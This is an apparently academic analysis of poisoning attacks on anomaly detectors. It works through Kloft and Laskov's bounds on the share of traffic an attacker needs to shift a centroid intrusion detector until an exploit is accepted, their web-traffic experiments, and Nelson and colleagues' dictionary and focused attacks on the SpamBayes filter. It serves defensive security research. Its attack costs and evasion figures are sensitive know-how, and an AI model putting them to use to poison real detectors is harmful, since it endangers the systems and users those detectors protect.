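An attacker below the critical share fails on average, but an operator wants to know whether this particular attacker could be lucky. By chance, attack points may arrive in quick succession, or several honest points in a row may happen to lie on the side of A. Kloft and Laskov therefore also bound the variance of the displacement:

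Var(Dᵢ) ≤ (aᵢ − bᵢ) (ν/(1 − ν))² + (ν² + 1 − bᵢ) / ((2n − 1)(1 − ν)²),

where bᵢ = (1 − (1 − ν)(2 − 1/n)/n)ⁱ. Both aᵢ and bᵢ fall to 0 as the attack goes on. The first term then vanishes, and the second settles at a value roughly proportional to 1/n.

Kloft and Laskov stress that the variance goes to 0 as n and the number of arrivals grow, but it may be too large to ignore for a window of ordinary size. With n = 1,000 and ν = 0.14, slightly below the critical 0.152, the expected displacement levels off at 0.163, which is 0.016 short of the required 0.179. In the long run, the variance bound allows a standard deviation of up to 0.026, more than the missing distance. Given only a mean and a variance, the best general bound (Cantelli's inequality) is a chance of at most 72 per cent that the centre is past 0.179 at a given moment, so the theorem does not rule out that the attacker succeeds by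 chance.

The bound allows even more variation during the climb. When the centre is halfway to its limit, at 0.081, the bound permits a standard deviation of about 0.085. The actual fluctuations are much smaller. Most of the permitted deviation comes from the proof, which treats the expected displacement as though it had been at its latest value from the start.

Solving the recursion for the variance exactly, instead of bounding it, shows how much smaller. After a long attack the variance is approximately

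(L(1 + L) + s²) / (2n),

where s² is the mean square of the honest points' positions along the line to A, a number between 0 and 1. The first part comes from the random order of arrivals and is present even if honest points have no spread at all in that direction. For n = 1,000 and ν = 0.14, the standard deviation is therefore between 0.010 and 0.024.

Even with the smaller of these figures, the missing 0.016 is only about 1.7 standard deviations, so if the fluctuations are roughly normal, the centre is past 0.179 about 5 per cent of the time. The attacker needs only one such moment and can recognise it, because they know where the centre is. A patient attacker with 14 per cent of the traffic will therefore probably succeed eventually, although the expected displacement never reaches D\*. Kloft and Laskov's claim that an attack below the limit fails "even with infinite effort" is true of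 the average but not of every run.

A safety margin and a larger window both reduce the danger. At a share of 10 per cent, the missing distance is 0.068, which is about 3 to 9 standard deviations, depending on s². A larger window helps because the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of n. With n = 100,000 and ν = 0.14, the standard deviation is at most 0.0024, so the missing distance of 0.016 is more than six standard deviations. The window size does not affect ν_crit, but it determines how far an operator can rely on ν_crit as a dividing line.

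A detector that keeps all its data has an advantage here, because its steps shrink as the data accumulate, so its fluctuations die away. An attacker below the critical share may get lucky early on but does not get unlimited further chances.

### The Monte Carlo check

Kloft and Laskov tested the theorem with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random arrivals and tracks the centre. They set ν = 0.05 and n = 100,000, drew the honest points uniformly over the unit circle, and ran the attack for 500,000 arrivals, or five window lengths. They averaged the results of ten runs. The formula predicts that the displacement will rise to 0.052 by the end of the run, just below the limit of 0.053, and the simulated displacement followed the predicted curve closely.

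A window this large makes close agreement likely. The standard deviation at the end of a single run is at most about 0.0054 by the variance bound and below 0.002 by the exact formula, and averaging ten runs reduces it further. The simulation is therefore a good test of the formula for the mean, but it was unlikely to show the lucky runs that are possible with a window of 1,000. It also draws its arrivals from the same model as the proof, with honest points centred on c₀ and a detector that accepts all of them, so it can check the algebra but not whether real traffic behaves as the model assumes.

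## Which constraints enter the bound, and what does each one change?

For an exploit at D\* = 0.179, the critical share is ν_crit = D\*/(1 + D\*), or 15.2 per cent. The attacker's share is the only limit on the attack in the formula, but the formula's derivation relies on others, such as the acceptance radius and the attacker's inability to remove data. The derivation also assumes that the attacker has perfect knowledge and unlimited time, and that the detector accepts every honest request.

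### When the detector rejects honest requests

The last of these assumptions fails once the circle has moved, because the detector rejects some of the honest requests behind it. In an extreme case, half of the honest requests lie one radius behind c₀ and half lie one radius ahead, so their mean is c₀, as the model requires. Once the centre moves slightly forward, the whole rear half falls outside the circle. The front half then pulls the centre towards A, and the centre ends up at least one radius from its starting point, however small the attacker's share.

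Kloft and Laskov prevent this with a limit that the operator enforces. When the detector rejects more than a share α of the honest points, it stops updating and returns to a safe state, which in their model is the original centre. (Their formal statement of the rule has its inequality the wrong way round, but the text is clear.)

The limit on the displacement again follows from a balance of push and pull, with lengths in units of r and the origin at c₀. An attack point still moves the centre forward by 1/n. The detector accepts at least a share 1 − α of the honest points, and each of these pulls the centre back by D/n. But the accepted points no longer average to 0. The rejected ones make up at most a share α of honest traffic, and none of them lies more than one radius behind c₀, so their absence adds at most α/n to the forward movement per honest arrival. The expected change at each arrival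 is therefore at most

(ν + α(1 − ν) − (1 − ν)(1 − α)D) / n.

This is zero when D equals

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)) = ν/((1 − ν)(1 − α)) + α/(1 − α),

which Kloft and Laskov prove to be an upper limit on the expected displacement.

The term ν/((1 − ν)(1 − α)) is the number of attack points per accepted honest point. It rises with α because fewer honest points are accepted. The term α/(1 − α) is the bias of the honest points that remain. For an attacker with 15 per cent of the traffic and α = 0.005, the first term raises the limit only from 0.1765 to 0.1774, while the bias adds another 0.0050. The total is 0.182, so the attacker can reach an exploit at 0.179 that the simpler formula puts just out of range.

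Kloft and Laskov treat α as negligible when they compute critical ratios, but the exact version takes only a few lines of algebra. Setting the limit equal to D\* and solving for ν gives

ν_crit = K/(1 + K), with K = D\*(1 − α) − α.

For D\* = 0.179 and α = 0.005, K is 0.173 and the critical share is 14.8 per cent instead of 15.2. Since 1 + K equals (1 − α)(1 + D\*), the formula can also be written as

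ν_crit = D\*/(1 + D\*) − α/((1 − α)(1 + D\*)).

For small α, the critical share thus falls by slightly less than α itself. That hardly matters for a distant exploit but may remove all protection against a near one:

| False-positive limit α | ν_crit for D\* = 0.05 | ν_crit for D\* = 0.179 | ν_crit for D\* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 15.2% | 50.0% |
| 0.005 | 4.3% | 14.8% | 49.7% |
| 0.01 | 3.8% | 14.3% | 49.5% |
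| 0.05 | none | 10.7% | 47.4% |
| 0.1 | none | 5.8% | 44.4% |

The bound gives no protection once α reaches D\*/(1 + D\*), the critical share for α = 0, because the bias alone could then move the centre far enough for the attack to succeed.

The critical share is lower with a limit on false alarms than without one because the figure without a limit, 15.2 per cent, assumes that the detector never rejects an honest request. Without that assumption or a limit, the critical share can fall to almost nothing, as in the example with two clusters. The limit restores most of the original guarantee.

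### How much the bound leaves out

The theorem's limit is exact for some distributions of honest traffic. Suppose a share α of honest requests lies one radius ahead of c₀, an equal share lies one radius behind it, and the rest lie at c₀. Once the centre has moved forward, the detector rejects exactly the rear group, and the push and pull balance at the theorem's limit.

For more evenly spread traffic the bound can be very loose, because the proof leaves out the resets. If honest points are spread uniformly over the circle, about 11 per cent of them lie outside it by the time the centre has moved 0.179 radii. An operator with α = 0.005 would have stopped the updates before the centre had moved 0.01 radii, so a steady push towards this exploit would fail whatever share of the traffic the attacker controlled. The theorem still does not rule out success with 14.8 per cent. The operator's protection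 beyond the guarantee depends on how many honest requests lie near the edge of the circle.

The proof also assumes that honest points are distributed symmetrically ahead of c₀ and behind it. Without this symmetry, the centre might tend to drift backwards, and returning it to c₀ would then help the attacker. Some detectors use a *kernel*, a function that compares inputs as though it had first mapped them into another space. Kernels let a simple sphere describe a complicated region of the original data. The proofs still apply in the new space because they use only distances and inner products, but common kernels can break the symmetry they assume. Kloft and Laskov acknowledge this and report that their bounds were still close in practice.

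Kloft and Laskov analyse only greedy-optimal attacks here, which may not be the best attacks against a detector that resets. An attacker who always pushes as hard as possible may cross the false-alarm limit and lose all progress, whereas one who watches the false alarms can pause just below it. Kloft and Laskov do not prove that the bound on the average displacement covers such an attacker, but it probably does, because no accepted point can add more than 1/n to the displacement and the estimate for the honest points does not depend on where the centre is.

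When α is above 0, the bound on the variance does not fall to 0 as the window grows, so a larger window no longer guarantees that luck will not help the attacker. At ν = 0.14 and α = 0.005, the bound allows a standard deviation of 0.044 however large the window is, while the expected displacement stops only 0.010 short of the exploit. Much of this allowed variance may be an artefact of the proof, which subtracts the smallest possible squared mean from an upper bound on the mean square and so counts uncertainty about the mean as fluctuation.

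Despite these gaps, the false-positive limit has the practical advantage that an operator can measure α. The operator cannot observe ν, because the attacker's requests pass as honest ones. On a server with 10,000 honest requests a day, a false-positive rate of 0.001 produces about 10 false alarms a day and a rate of 0.005 produces about 50, so the two rates are easy to tell apart. With only 200 honest requests, even the higher rate would produce about one false alarm, which would do little to distinguish them.

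If the operator counts every rejected request as a false alarm, an attacker could stop the detector from learning at any time by sending a stream of strange requests. The operator can avoid this by testing each new centre against a stored set of requests known to be harmless, provided that the set keeps up with legitimate changes in the traffic.

### The radius

The acceptance radius, which the detector itself enforces, stops any attack point from moving the centre by more than r/n. Suppose instead that the detector learned from points up to g radii away. The same balance would then give a limit of gν/(1 − ν) and a critical share of

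ν_crit = D\*/(g + D\*).

With g = 10, an attacker would need only 1.8 per cent of the traffic to get the exploit at 0.179 accepted.

The filter does not raise the share needed by an attacker who only repeats the exploit. If the detector learned from every input and every attack point were the exploit, the centre would settle at ν(1 + D\*). It would reach D\* at ν = D\*/(1 + D\*), which is also the critical share with the filter in place. The shares are equal because the ideal attack point, one radius ahead of the centre, coincides with the exploit A at the moment of success. The filter rules out inputs more extreme than the exploit.

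Some experiments deliberately bypass this filter. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) places recorded attacks in the training data as though they were normal. The study uses these recordings for evaluation and does not assume that a real attacker would have such a well-curated collection. Such results apply to a detector trained on unfiltered data and cannot be compared directly with a critical ratio for a detector that checks every point.

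The size of r matters far more than small changes in α. Since D\* = ||A − c₀||/r − 1, the critical share for negligible α can be written as

ν_crit = 1 − r/||A − c₀||.

Enlarging the radius by 5 per cent to avoid a few false alarms reduces the critical share for this exploit from 15.2 to 10.9 per cent. A detector that adjusted its own radius would be more vulnerable, because an attacker could then enlarge the circle as well as move it. Kloft and Laskov keep r fixed for this reason.

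### What the attacker can do to other people's data

The server's access controls restrict the attacker to adding data. The bound therefore assumes that honest points always enter the mean with their full weight and that points leave the window only through the removal rule. If the access controls fail, the bound no longer applies. For example, a detector with the average-out rule stores only its centre, so an attacker who can overwrite that centre can defeat it without sending any traffic.

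The attacker may also be able to keep honest data out without touching the server. If 1,000 attack requests a day compete with 10,000 honest ones, the attacker's share is 9.1 per cent. If the attacker can block half of the honest visitors, perhaps by overloading a network link they use, the share rises to 16.7 per cent, above the critical share. The operator would probably notice the drop in traffic but might not connect it with poisoning.

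In other systems, the attacker can do more than add data. In *federated learning*, several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. *WeiDetect* (2025) considers an insider who can alter the stored traffic of the participants they have compromised. It limits the attacker to one third of the participants, on the grounds that the usual method of averaging participants' contributions stops working beyond that. This limit is a share of participants rather than data points, so it can't be compared with ν.

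Malware detectors also depend on labels, which an attacker may be able to influence without write access. Developers often use antivirus programs to label training files as harmless or malicious. *Trust Under Siege* (2025) describes how an attacker can insert byte patterns that antivirus programs recognise into harmless Android apps, which then enter the training data with the wrong label. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) tested such attacks at five poisoning ratios and found them effective against chosen targets when Microsoft Defender was the only source of labels. The centroid detector uses no labels, but its attacker exploits its own test for what is normal in much the same way.

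### What the attacker knows

Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge, partly on the basis of Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security must not depend on keeping its workings secret. A realistic attacker may know much less. Biggio and colleagues distinguish knowledge of the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the model's parameters and any feedback the attacker can get from the model. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025), a study of attacks on network intrusion detectors, argues, however, that full access to the training data is often impractical.

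An operator gains little if the attacker's knowledge is imperfect. Suppose the attacker can place each point on the edge of the circle but always aims in a direction that is off by some fixed angle. The centre then settles ν/(1 − ν) radii away in that direction. With an error of 20 degrees, the share needed for the exploit at 0.179 rises only from 15.2 to 16.2 per cent. At 45 degrees it is 22 per cent. The attack becomes impossible only when the error exceeds about 58 degrees, because the circle then misses A however far it moves.

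It would be unwise to count secrecy as a constraint. An attacker who is unsure of the radius can place every point 10 per cent short of the edge, which raises the critical share to 16.6 per cent. Attackers can also get a reasonable estimate of both the profile and the radius. In *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*, Fogla and Lee (2006) describe an attacker who builds an artificial profile from a sample of normal packets and guesses the threshold from the false-positive rate that an operator would want. The attacker does not always need to see much of the network either. In *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025), poisoning the traffic of a single device was enough to influence how a network detector classified attacks.

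### How long the attack can last

The critical ratio describes an attacker with unlimited time. A deadline enters through the factor 1 − aᵢ, the part of the distance to the limit that the centre has covered after i arrivals. Under the false-positive limit,

aᵢ = (1 − (1 − ν)(1 − α)/n)ⁱ,

so for small α the speed is almost the same as before. An attacker who has to finish early needs a larger share. For the exploit at 0.179 and negligible α, it is 16.3 per cent if the expected displacement has to reach the exploit within 3n arrivals, 25 per cent within n, and 41 per cent within n/2.

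The attacker faces a deadline if the operator is going to repair the vulnerable program, because the exploit is then useless even if the detector accepts it. The operator could also impose a deadline by restoring a clean centre at regular intervals. With a window of 10,000 points on the server that receives 10,000 honest requests a day, restoring the centre about once a day would force the attacker to supply roughly 25 per cent of the data. But each restoration also discards what the detector has learned about honest changes, unless somebody checks the new data before adding it to the clean state. If daily checks were practical, the detector would hardly need to learn from unchecked traffic.

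### Inputs that the attacker can only partly control

A person who sends an HTTP request chooses every byte of it, but attackers on other systems often have less freedom. Many network detectors use *flows*, summaries of a whole connection that include its duration and the sizes of its packets. Some of these values depend on the victim's replies, which the attacker can influence only through their own packets. Biggio and colleagues include such limits in the attacker's capability, along with the requirement that a modified attack still work.

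For the centroid detector, controlling only some of the features has the same effect as poor aim. The attacker can push only in the directions of the features they control, and at best the other features of their points average out as they do in honest traffic. If the controllable features account for half of the squared distance between c₀ and A, the best push is 45 degrees off the direct line, and the critical share rises from 15.2 to 22 per cent. If they account for less than 28 per cent of the squared distance, no share of the traffic is enough. This limit can therefore make the attack impossible, whereas most of the others only make it slower or harder.

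Little control may still be enough to defeat another learner. Severi (2024), in *On the Robustness of Machine Learning Training in Security Sensitive Environments*, identified only 17 features that a realistic attacker could alter in EMBER, a standard dataset of features from Windows programs. He tested defences against attacks that altered only these features, in 6,000 harmless programs that made up 1 per cent of the training data. The attacks planted a *backdoor*, a pattern that makes the model classify any malware carrying it as harmless.

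Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, report backdoors in flow-based detectors after poisoning as little as 0.001 per cent of the training data, about 15,000 times less than the centroid detector's critical share for the exploit at 0.179. This is probably because honest traffic rarely contains the backdoor's pattern and so does little to counteract the poisoned examples, whereas the honest requests that the centroid detector accepts pull its centre back on average.

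### Points that no valid input can produce

Kloft and Laskov's attacker chooses a point in *feature space*, the space of numbers that the detector calculates from a request. But the server receives bytes, and many points in feature space don't correspond to any sequence of bytes. The attacker can't set the counts of three-byte sequences independently, because neighbouring sequences overlap. For example, a request that contains "abc" and "xyz" must contain other three-byte sequences too. Even a string as short as "abcxyz" also contains "bcx" and "cxy".

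Finding the byte sequence closest to a given point is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of such a problem in a time that grows only moderately with its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Kloft and Laskov take this result from Fogla and Lee, who studied a related task in which an attacker encrypts an exploit and pads it with extra bytes so that its statistics match normal traffic as closely as possible. Fogla and Lee proved that finding the best match is NP-complete, but they also showed that standard solvers and a simple step-by-step search can find good approximations.

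This hardness gives the defender little protection because an attacker does not need the best possible request. Kloft and Laskov's attacker joins pieces of real requests in proportions that approximate the ideal point. Each join adds only two unwanted three-byte sequences, which is negligible in an average request of about 490 bytes. The resulting requests may be conspicuously long. The attacker puts the added text where the server will ignore it, either in the body of a type of request that does not need one or in an invented header.

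Recent work on network and malware detectors describes the problem in more general terms. According to *REPLICANT* (2026), a realistic modification of a malicious program has to

- use only changes that an attacker could make in practice;
- preserve what the program does;
- look plausible when a person inspects it;
- survive the processing that precedes detection.

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) notes that success rates measured in feature space consistently overestimate what attackers can achieve with real inputs. *CaFA* (2025) notes that feature-space attacks often change many features, or a few by large amounts, which makes the attacks easier to notice and may mean they take more effort to carry out.

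In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) used seven standard methods to try to deceive a neural network by altering network connections. The neural network had already been trained on NSL-KDD, a public dataset of such connections. They then checked whether each altered connection was possible. For example, a connection can't use two transport protocols at once, and its service has to match its protocol. Up to 80.3 per cent of the altered connections broke such rules. When the researchers removed these, the severity of most attacks fell by between 52 and 99.8 per cent.

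These reductions probably overstate the protection. Grini and colleagues generated attacks without regard to the rules and then discarded the invalid ones, while a competent attacker would search among valid inputs from the start. An input can also pass such checks and still be impossible. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) enforced eight arithmetic relations between features and still could not guarantee that a real sequence of packets existed for every altered flow.

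The theorems can safely omit the requirement that inputs be valid, because the valid points are a subset of those available to Kloft and Laskov's attacker. Restricting the attacker to valid points cannot increase the largest possible gain, so a limit on their attacker also applies to the real one, who may need a larger share of the data. If every valid request achieved only half the ideal push, the critical share for the exploit at 0.179 would be 26 per cent instead of 15.2.

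The simplification is safe only for guarantees. It does not show that an attack with 16 per cent of the traffic will work on a real server, because the requests it needs might not exist. Grini and colleagues also warn that overestimating the attacker may lead defenders to spend money in the wrong place.

### Which limits can a defender rely on?

Including a constraint that the attacker can evade makes the critical share too high, and an attacker with a smaller share may then defeat an operator who trusts the figure. Leaving out a real constraint is safe. Before using a constraint to raise the figure, the operator should know who can check that it holds. The percentages below are for the exploit at D\* = 0.179, starting from 15.2 per cent and changing one assumption at a time.

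| Constraint | Effect on the critical share | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Some honest traffic keeps arriving | Without it there is no critical share, and any exploit gets through eventually | The operator can cap the traffic from each source, but nobody can observe ν directly |
| False-positive limit | 14.8% with α = 0.005; without a limit it can fall to almost nothing | The operator, using requests known to be harmless |
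| Acceptance radius | 10.9% if r is 5 per cent larger; 1.8% if the detector learns from points ten radii away | The operator, from the detector's settings |
| Add-only access | If the attacker can overwrite the centre, they need no traffic at all | The operator, through access controls and by watching for missing honest traffic |
| Imperfect knowledge | 16.2% if the attacker's aim is 20 degrees off | Nobody |
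| Limited time | 25% if the attack has to succeed within n arrivals | The operator, by restoring a clean centre |
| Partial control of features | 22% if the attacker controls half of the squared distance; below 28 per cent, no share is enough | The operator, if the system fixes the other features |
| Valid inputs only | Higher by an unknown amount | Nobody in general, because the best valid attack is hard to find |

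## What shares were needed on real web, email and network traffic?

The exploit at D\* = 0.179 is a real attack on WebDAV, a file-sharing feature of Microsoft's IIS 5.0 web server. Kloft and Laskov measured its distance in a study of recorded web traffic. They used the same recordings to check whether the attack starts to work at 15.2 per cent, the critical share that follows from this distance.

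### The recordings and the exploits

Kloft and Laskov recorded 145,069 HTTP requests over ten days at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute. They randomly selected 2,950 of these, about 2 per cent, and took the honest traffic for all their experiments from this pool.

The malicious requests came from Metasploit, a toolkit that security testers use to attack systems with known exploits. Kloft and Laskov launched 20 exploits in a virtual network, which gave them 69 attack instances, since an exploit can take more than one form. They then made incidental details match those of the honest requests, for example by replacing the web addresses with those of a real server. Otherwise the detector might have flagged the requests because of traces of the test network rather than because of the exploits.

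The detector counts the three-byte sequences (*3-grams*) in a request and scales the resulting vector to length 1 so that the length of the request doesn't matter. Kloft and Laskov chose this representation after comparing it with counts of single bytes and of pairs over 1,000 random divisions of the data. They scored each version by how many exploits it caught while rejecting fewer than 1 per cent of honest requests, with 1 as the perfect score. Single bytes scored 0.913, pairs 0.979 and 3-grams 0.987, so the 3-gram detector works well on these exploits before anyone poisons it. A more elaborate kernel raised its score only to 0.989, so they kept the plain distance.

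### The critical shares

To find the critical shares, Kloft and Laskov drew 1,000 honest requests, computed the centre and set the radius for a false-positive rate of 0.001. They took the median distance of each exploit's instances from the boundary and converted it into a share with the formula D\*/(1 + D\*). They repeated the procedure ten times, and the results hardly varied. The table shows eight of the 20 exploits. Its last column converts the share into requests a day for a site like FIRST, which received about 14,500 honest requests a day.

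| Exploit | Distance outside the boundary (D\*) | Critical share | Attack requests a day at FIRST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin Overflow | 0.058 | 5.5% | 840 |
| AWStats ConfigDir Execution | 0.067 | 6.3% | 970 |
| PHP Include | 0.097 | 8.8% | 1,410 |
| Pajax Execute | 0.107 | 9.7% | 1,550 |
| Edirectory Host | 0.153 | 13.2% | 2,220 |
| IIS 5.0 IDQ exploit | 0.162 | 14.0% | 2,350 |
| ApacheChunkedEncoding | 0.176 | 15.0% | 2,550 |
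| IIS 5.0 WebDAV exploit | 0.179 | 15.2% | 2,600 |

Kloft and Laskov summarise their results as "5 to 20 percent of traffic", but no exploit in their table needs more than 15.2 per cent, so they seem to have rounded the upper figure up generously.

The shares fall into two groups. Five exploits need less than 10 per cent, and the other 15 all need between 13.2 and 15.2 per cent. The scaling of the vectors probably explains why so many lie close together. If the centre c has length m, a request x of length 1 lies at a distance from it given by

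||x − c||² = 1 + m² − 2 x · c.

Counts of 3-grams are never negative, so x · c can't be negative, and it is zero when the request shares no 3-gram with the training data. A request can therefore be at most √(1 + m²) from the centre. An exploit made almost entirely of unfamiliar bytes is already close to that maximum, so making it more unusual would hardly raise the share of the data its attacker must control.

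The radius, on the other hand, depends on the most unusual honest requests. With 1,000 training points and a false-positive rate of 0.001, the circle has to enclose all of them except perhaps one. If a legitimate program sends a site very unusual requests and the operator doesn't want to reject them, the radius has to grow, which lowers the critical share for every exploit. The figures in the table therefore depend as much on FIRST's visitors as on the exploits.

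### An attacker who supplies all the data

Kloft and Laskov also tested an attacker with full control of the traffic. They chose the nearest-out rule, which removes the stored point closest to the new one, because they considered the other rules too easy to defeat. The window held 250 requests, and they picked one instance of each exploit at random.

All 20 attacks succeeded. The attacker had to overwrite between 2 and 35 per cent of the window, or between 5 and about 88 points. (Kloft and Laskov's earlier version of the article, from 2010, gives 0 to 35 per cent.) Progress was linear, as in the simulations with artificial data, but at only about half the theoretical rate for average-out.

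Kloft and Laskov had expected the two rules to perform about equally here, because nearest-out slows the attacker only if the data have few dimensions, and the recorded requests had many. It took about 250 independent directions to account for 99 per cent of the variation among 1,000 requests. They attribute the slower progress to the approximations they needed for real byte sequences. In particular, the scaling forces every attack request to have length 1, which the ideal attack point generally doesn't have.

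The lower end of the range, five replacements, shows that the table of distances can overstate how far an attacker must move the centre. One replacement moves the centre by at most roughly 2/n of a radius, where n is the window size, when a point at the back of the circle is replaced by one at the front. Five replacements in a window of 250 can therefore move it about 0.04 radii. An exploit that got through after five replacements must have started nearer to the boundary than any exploit in the table, where the closest is at 0.058 radii. The table gives the median distance for each exploit with a window of 1,000, but an attacker can choose the instance closest to the boundary.

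### Choosing the false-positive limit

An operator who stops the updates when too many honest requests are rejected has to set a limit on the false-positive rate. A low limit would switch off learning almost permanently, and a high one would let the attack finish unnoticed. To choose their limit, Kloft and Laskov started with a detector that rejected about 0.1 per cent of honest requests and fed it a mixture of honest requests and attack points aimed at the WebDAV exploit. After every step they measured the false-positive rate on 500 other honest requests. They repeated this for various shares of attack traffic and recorded the highest rate seen in 10,000 steps and ten runs. From these maxima they concluded that a limit of α = 0.005 would not disturb normal operation.

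With 500 test requests, the measured rate can only change in steps of 0.2 percentage points. The chosen limit separates two rejected requests from three. This is a coarse basis for a safety mechanism, and an operator would need a much larger test set.

A more serious problem is that the attack hardly raises the false-positive rate on data like these. For honest requests spread evenly over a flat circle, the rate would rise to about 11 per cent by the time the attack succeeded. Kloft and Laskov's plot of the maxima covers rates only up to 1 per cent, although it includes attackers with up to a quarter of the traffic. The reason is probably the number of dimensions. In a space with hundreds of directions, most honest requests lie almost at right angles to the line from the centre to the exploit. If such a request starts at distance ρ from the centre, and the centre moves by D radii, the new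 distance is

√(ρ² + D² r²).

For D = 0.179, this exceeds r only if ρ was already more than 98.4 per cent of r, so the detector starts to reject only honest requests that were already close to the boundary. The operator can trust the theorem's guarantee at α = 0.005, but shouldn't count on false alarms to reveal the attack before it succeeds.

### Did the attacks fail where the formula said they would?

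Kloft and Laskov ran the WebDAV attack against an average-out detector for ten window lengths, with the attacker controlling 5, 10, 14 and 16 per cent of the traffic. According to the formula, the centre's displacement should level off at 0.053, 0.111, 0.163 and 0.190 radii, so only the 16 per cent attack should reach the exploit. As expected, the attack succeeded at 16 per cent and failed at 14 per cent. Kloft and Laskov call their bounds "surprisingly tight in practice".

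They repeated the test with ALT-N WebAdmin, the exploit closest to the boundary. They report that the attack succeeded at the predicted share of 5.5 per cent and failed at "a slightly smaller ν = 0.45". The second figure must be a misprint for 0.045, the share marked in the accompanying plot. The plot also gives the share for the successful attack as 6 per cent instead of 5.5. The higher figure is more plausible, because the critical share itself is not quite enough on average. At 6 per cent the formula predicts success after about 2.5 window lengths.

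The true threshold on these data therefore lies between 14 and 16 per cent for the WebDAV exploit and between 4.5 and 6 per cent for ALT-N. Kloft and Laskov compare the WebDAV result with 15.2 per cent, the formula's figure for a negligible false-positive rate. With α = 0.005, the correct guarantee is 14.8 per cent for WebDAV, and for ALT-N it is 5.0 per cent instead of 5.5. All four figures fall within the tested ranges, so the results agree well with the formula but can't distinguish between its two versions.

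The successful WebDAV attack moved the centre by 0.18 radii with 16 per cent of the traffic, so its attack points must have achieved, on average, at least nine tenths of the ideal push. In the experiment with full control, the attacks made only half the ideal progress. The two experiments used different removal rules, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that an attacker who has to send real bytes may need more than 16 per cent. The test confirms the balance between attack points and honest points, but it is weaker evidence about what a real attacker could do with a given share.

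The honest traffic was also easier to handle than a live server's, because Kloft and Laskov drew requests repeatedly at random from a fixed set of 500, so their mean could not drift as it does between day and night on a real site. The recordings cover ten days at one institute, and the exploits target software from around 2000, such as IIS 4.0 and 5.0. Operators should not apply the percentages to a modern site without measuring that site's own distances. The same method needs only a sample of honest requests and the exploits that the operator is worried about.

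### The price of 15 per cent

For the WebDAV exploit at a site like FIRST, the attacker must send more than 2,600 requests a day, or one every 33 seconds. A single computer can easily do that. At a large site that receives 100 million honest requests a day, the same share would be 17.9 million attack requests a day, or about 207 every second. For ALT-N WebAdmin, the attacker would need 5.8 million a day, or about 67 every second.

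On these figures, an ordinary home connection could carry the attack, although Kloft and Laskov expected the bandwidth to be exorbitantly expensive on a highly visible site. If the attack requests are as long as FIRST's honest ones, which average 489 bytes, sending 207 a second takes about 0.8 megabits per second. Requests ten times as long would take about 8 megabits per second.

Sending that many requests without being noticed is harder. If the large site accepted at most 1,000 requests a day from any one address, the attacker would need about 17,900 addresses, while three would be enough at FIRST. Such a limit takes the operator little effort, and it makes the number of addresses needed to reach the critical share grow with the size of the site. It would not stop an attacker who already controls tens of thousands of hijacked computers.

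The operator of a larger site also has less time to respond. With 16 per cent of the traffic and a window of 1,000, the attacker's 540 or so requests take between four and five hours at FIRST, but under three seconds at the large site. Heavy traffic therefore protects the detector only if the operator enlarges the window, for instance to a full day of requests.

### A spam filter that fails at 1 per cent

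Other studies of that period measured the attacker's share without a formula to predict it. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter that had been downloaded more than 700,000 times. The attacker wants the filter to reject legitimate mail, so that the victim either loses an important message or stops using the filter.

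SpamBayes learns a score for every word. Among N_S spam messages and N_H legitimate ones, suppose that N_S(w) and N_H(w) contain the word w. The raw score is

P(w) = N_H N_S(w) / (N_H N_S(w) + N_S N_H(w)),

which is near 0 for words that occur mainly in legitimate mail and near 1 for words that occur mainly in spam. The filter adjusts the scores of words it has rarely seen and combines the most telling ones, at most 150, into a score for the whole message. Up to 0.15 the message counts as legitimate, above 0.9 as spam, and in between as "unsure".

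In the *dictionary attack*, the attacker sends spam containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. The filter trains on these messages as spam, which raises the spam score of every word in them. Nelson and colleagues show that adding a word to the attack message never weakens the attack, because it doesn't affect the scores of other words and can only raise the score of a future message. The best attack message would therefore contain every word that could occur in the victim's mail, and a dictionary is a practical approximation of that.

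Nelson and colleagues used a public collection of 92,189 emails, in which most of the legitimate ones came from the energy company Enron. They trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and added enough attack messages to make up between 0.1 and 10 per cent of the training set. One version of the attack used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a network of discussion groups, and did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack messages, 1 per cent of the training set, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36 per cent of legitimate mail, and the researchers judged the filter useless at that rate.

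The formula for the score shows why so few messages are enough. Take a word that occurs in 20 of the 5,000 legitimate messages and in none of the 5,000 spam messages. Its score is 0. After 101 attack messages it is

5,000 × 101 / (5,000 × 101 + 5,101 × 20) = 0.83.

The attack raises the score of a common word much less. If a word occurs in 1,000 legitimate messages and 100 spam messages, its score rises only from 0.09 to 0.16. The attacker supplies 1 per cent of all messages, but 83 per cent of those that contain the rare word. Honest messages counteract the attack only if they contain the same words, and most don't contain any particular rare word. In the centroid detector, by contrast, every accepted honest request pulls on the same centre.

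The figure of 1 per cent also depends on counting messages rather than words, and the attack messages are extremely long. At 2 per cent of the messages, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so the attacker supplied about 86 per cent of the words. Nelson and colleagues point this out, and remark that the number of messages is more visible. If a filter did not train on extremely long messages, the attacker would have to send many more messages.

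In a *focused attack*, the attacker wants to block one message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and guesses some of the words in it. Nelson and colleagues tested this with 20 target messages and a training set of 5,000. With 300 attack messages, guessing 30 per cent of each target's words changed the filter's verdict on 60 per cent of the targets. They describe these 300 messages as 16 per cent of the original training set, but 300 out of 5,000 is 6 per cent. With 100 attack messages and half of the words guessed, the filter misclassified 32 per cent of the targets.

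Blocking a single message thus took more attack messages than ruining the whole filter, at least partly because the attacker in the focused attack has to guess the target's words, while the dictionary contains most of the words in any target. But the focused attack uses short messages and largely does not affect the rest of the victim's mail.

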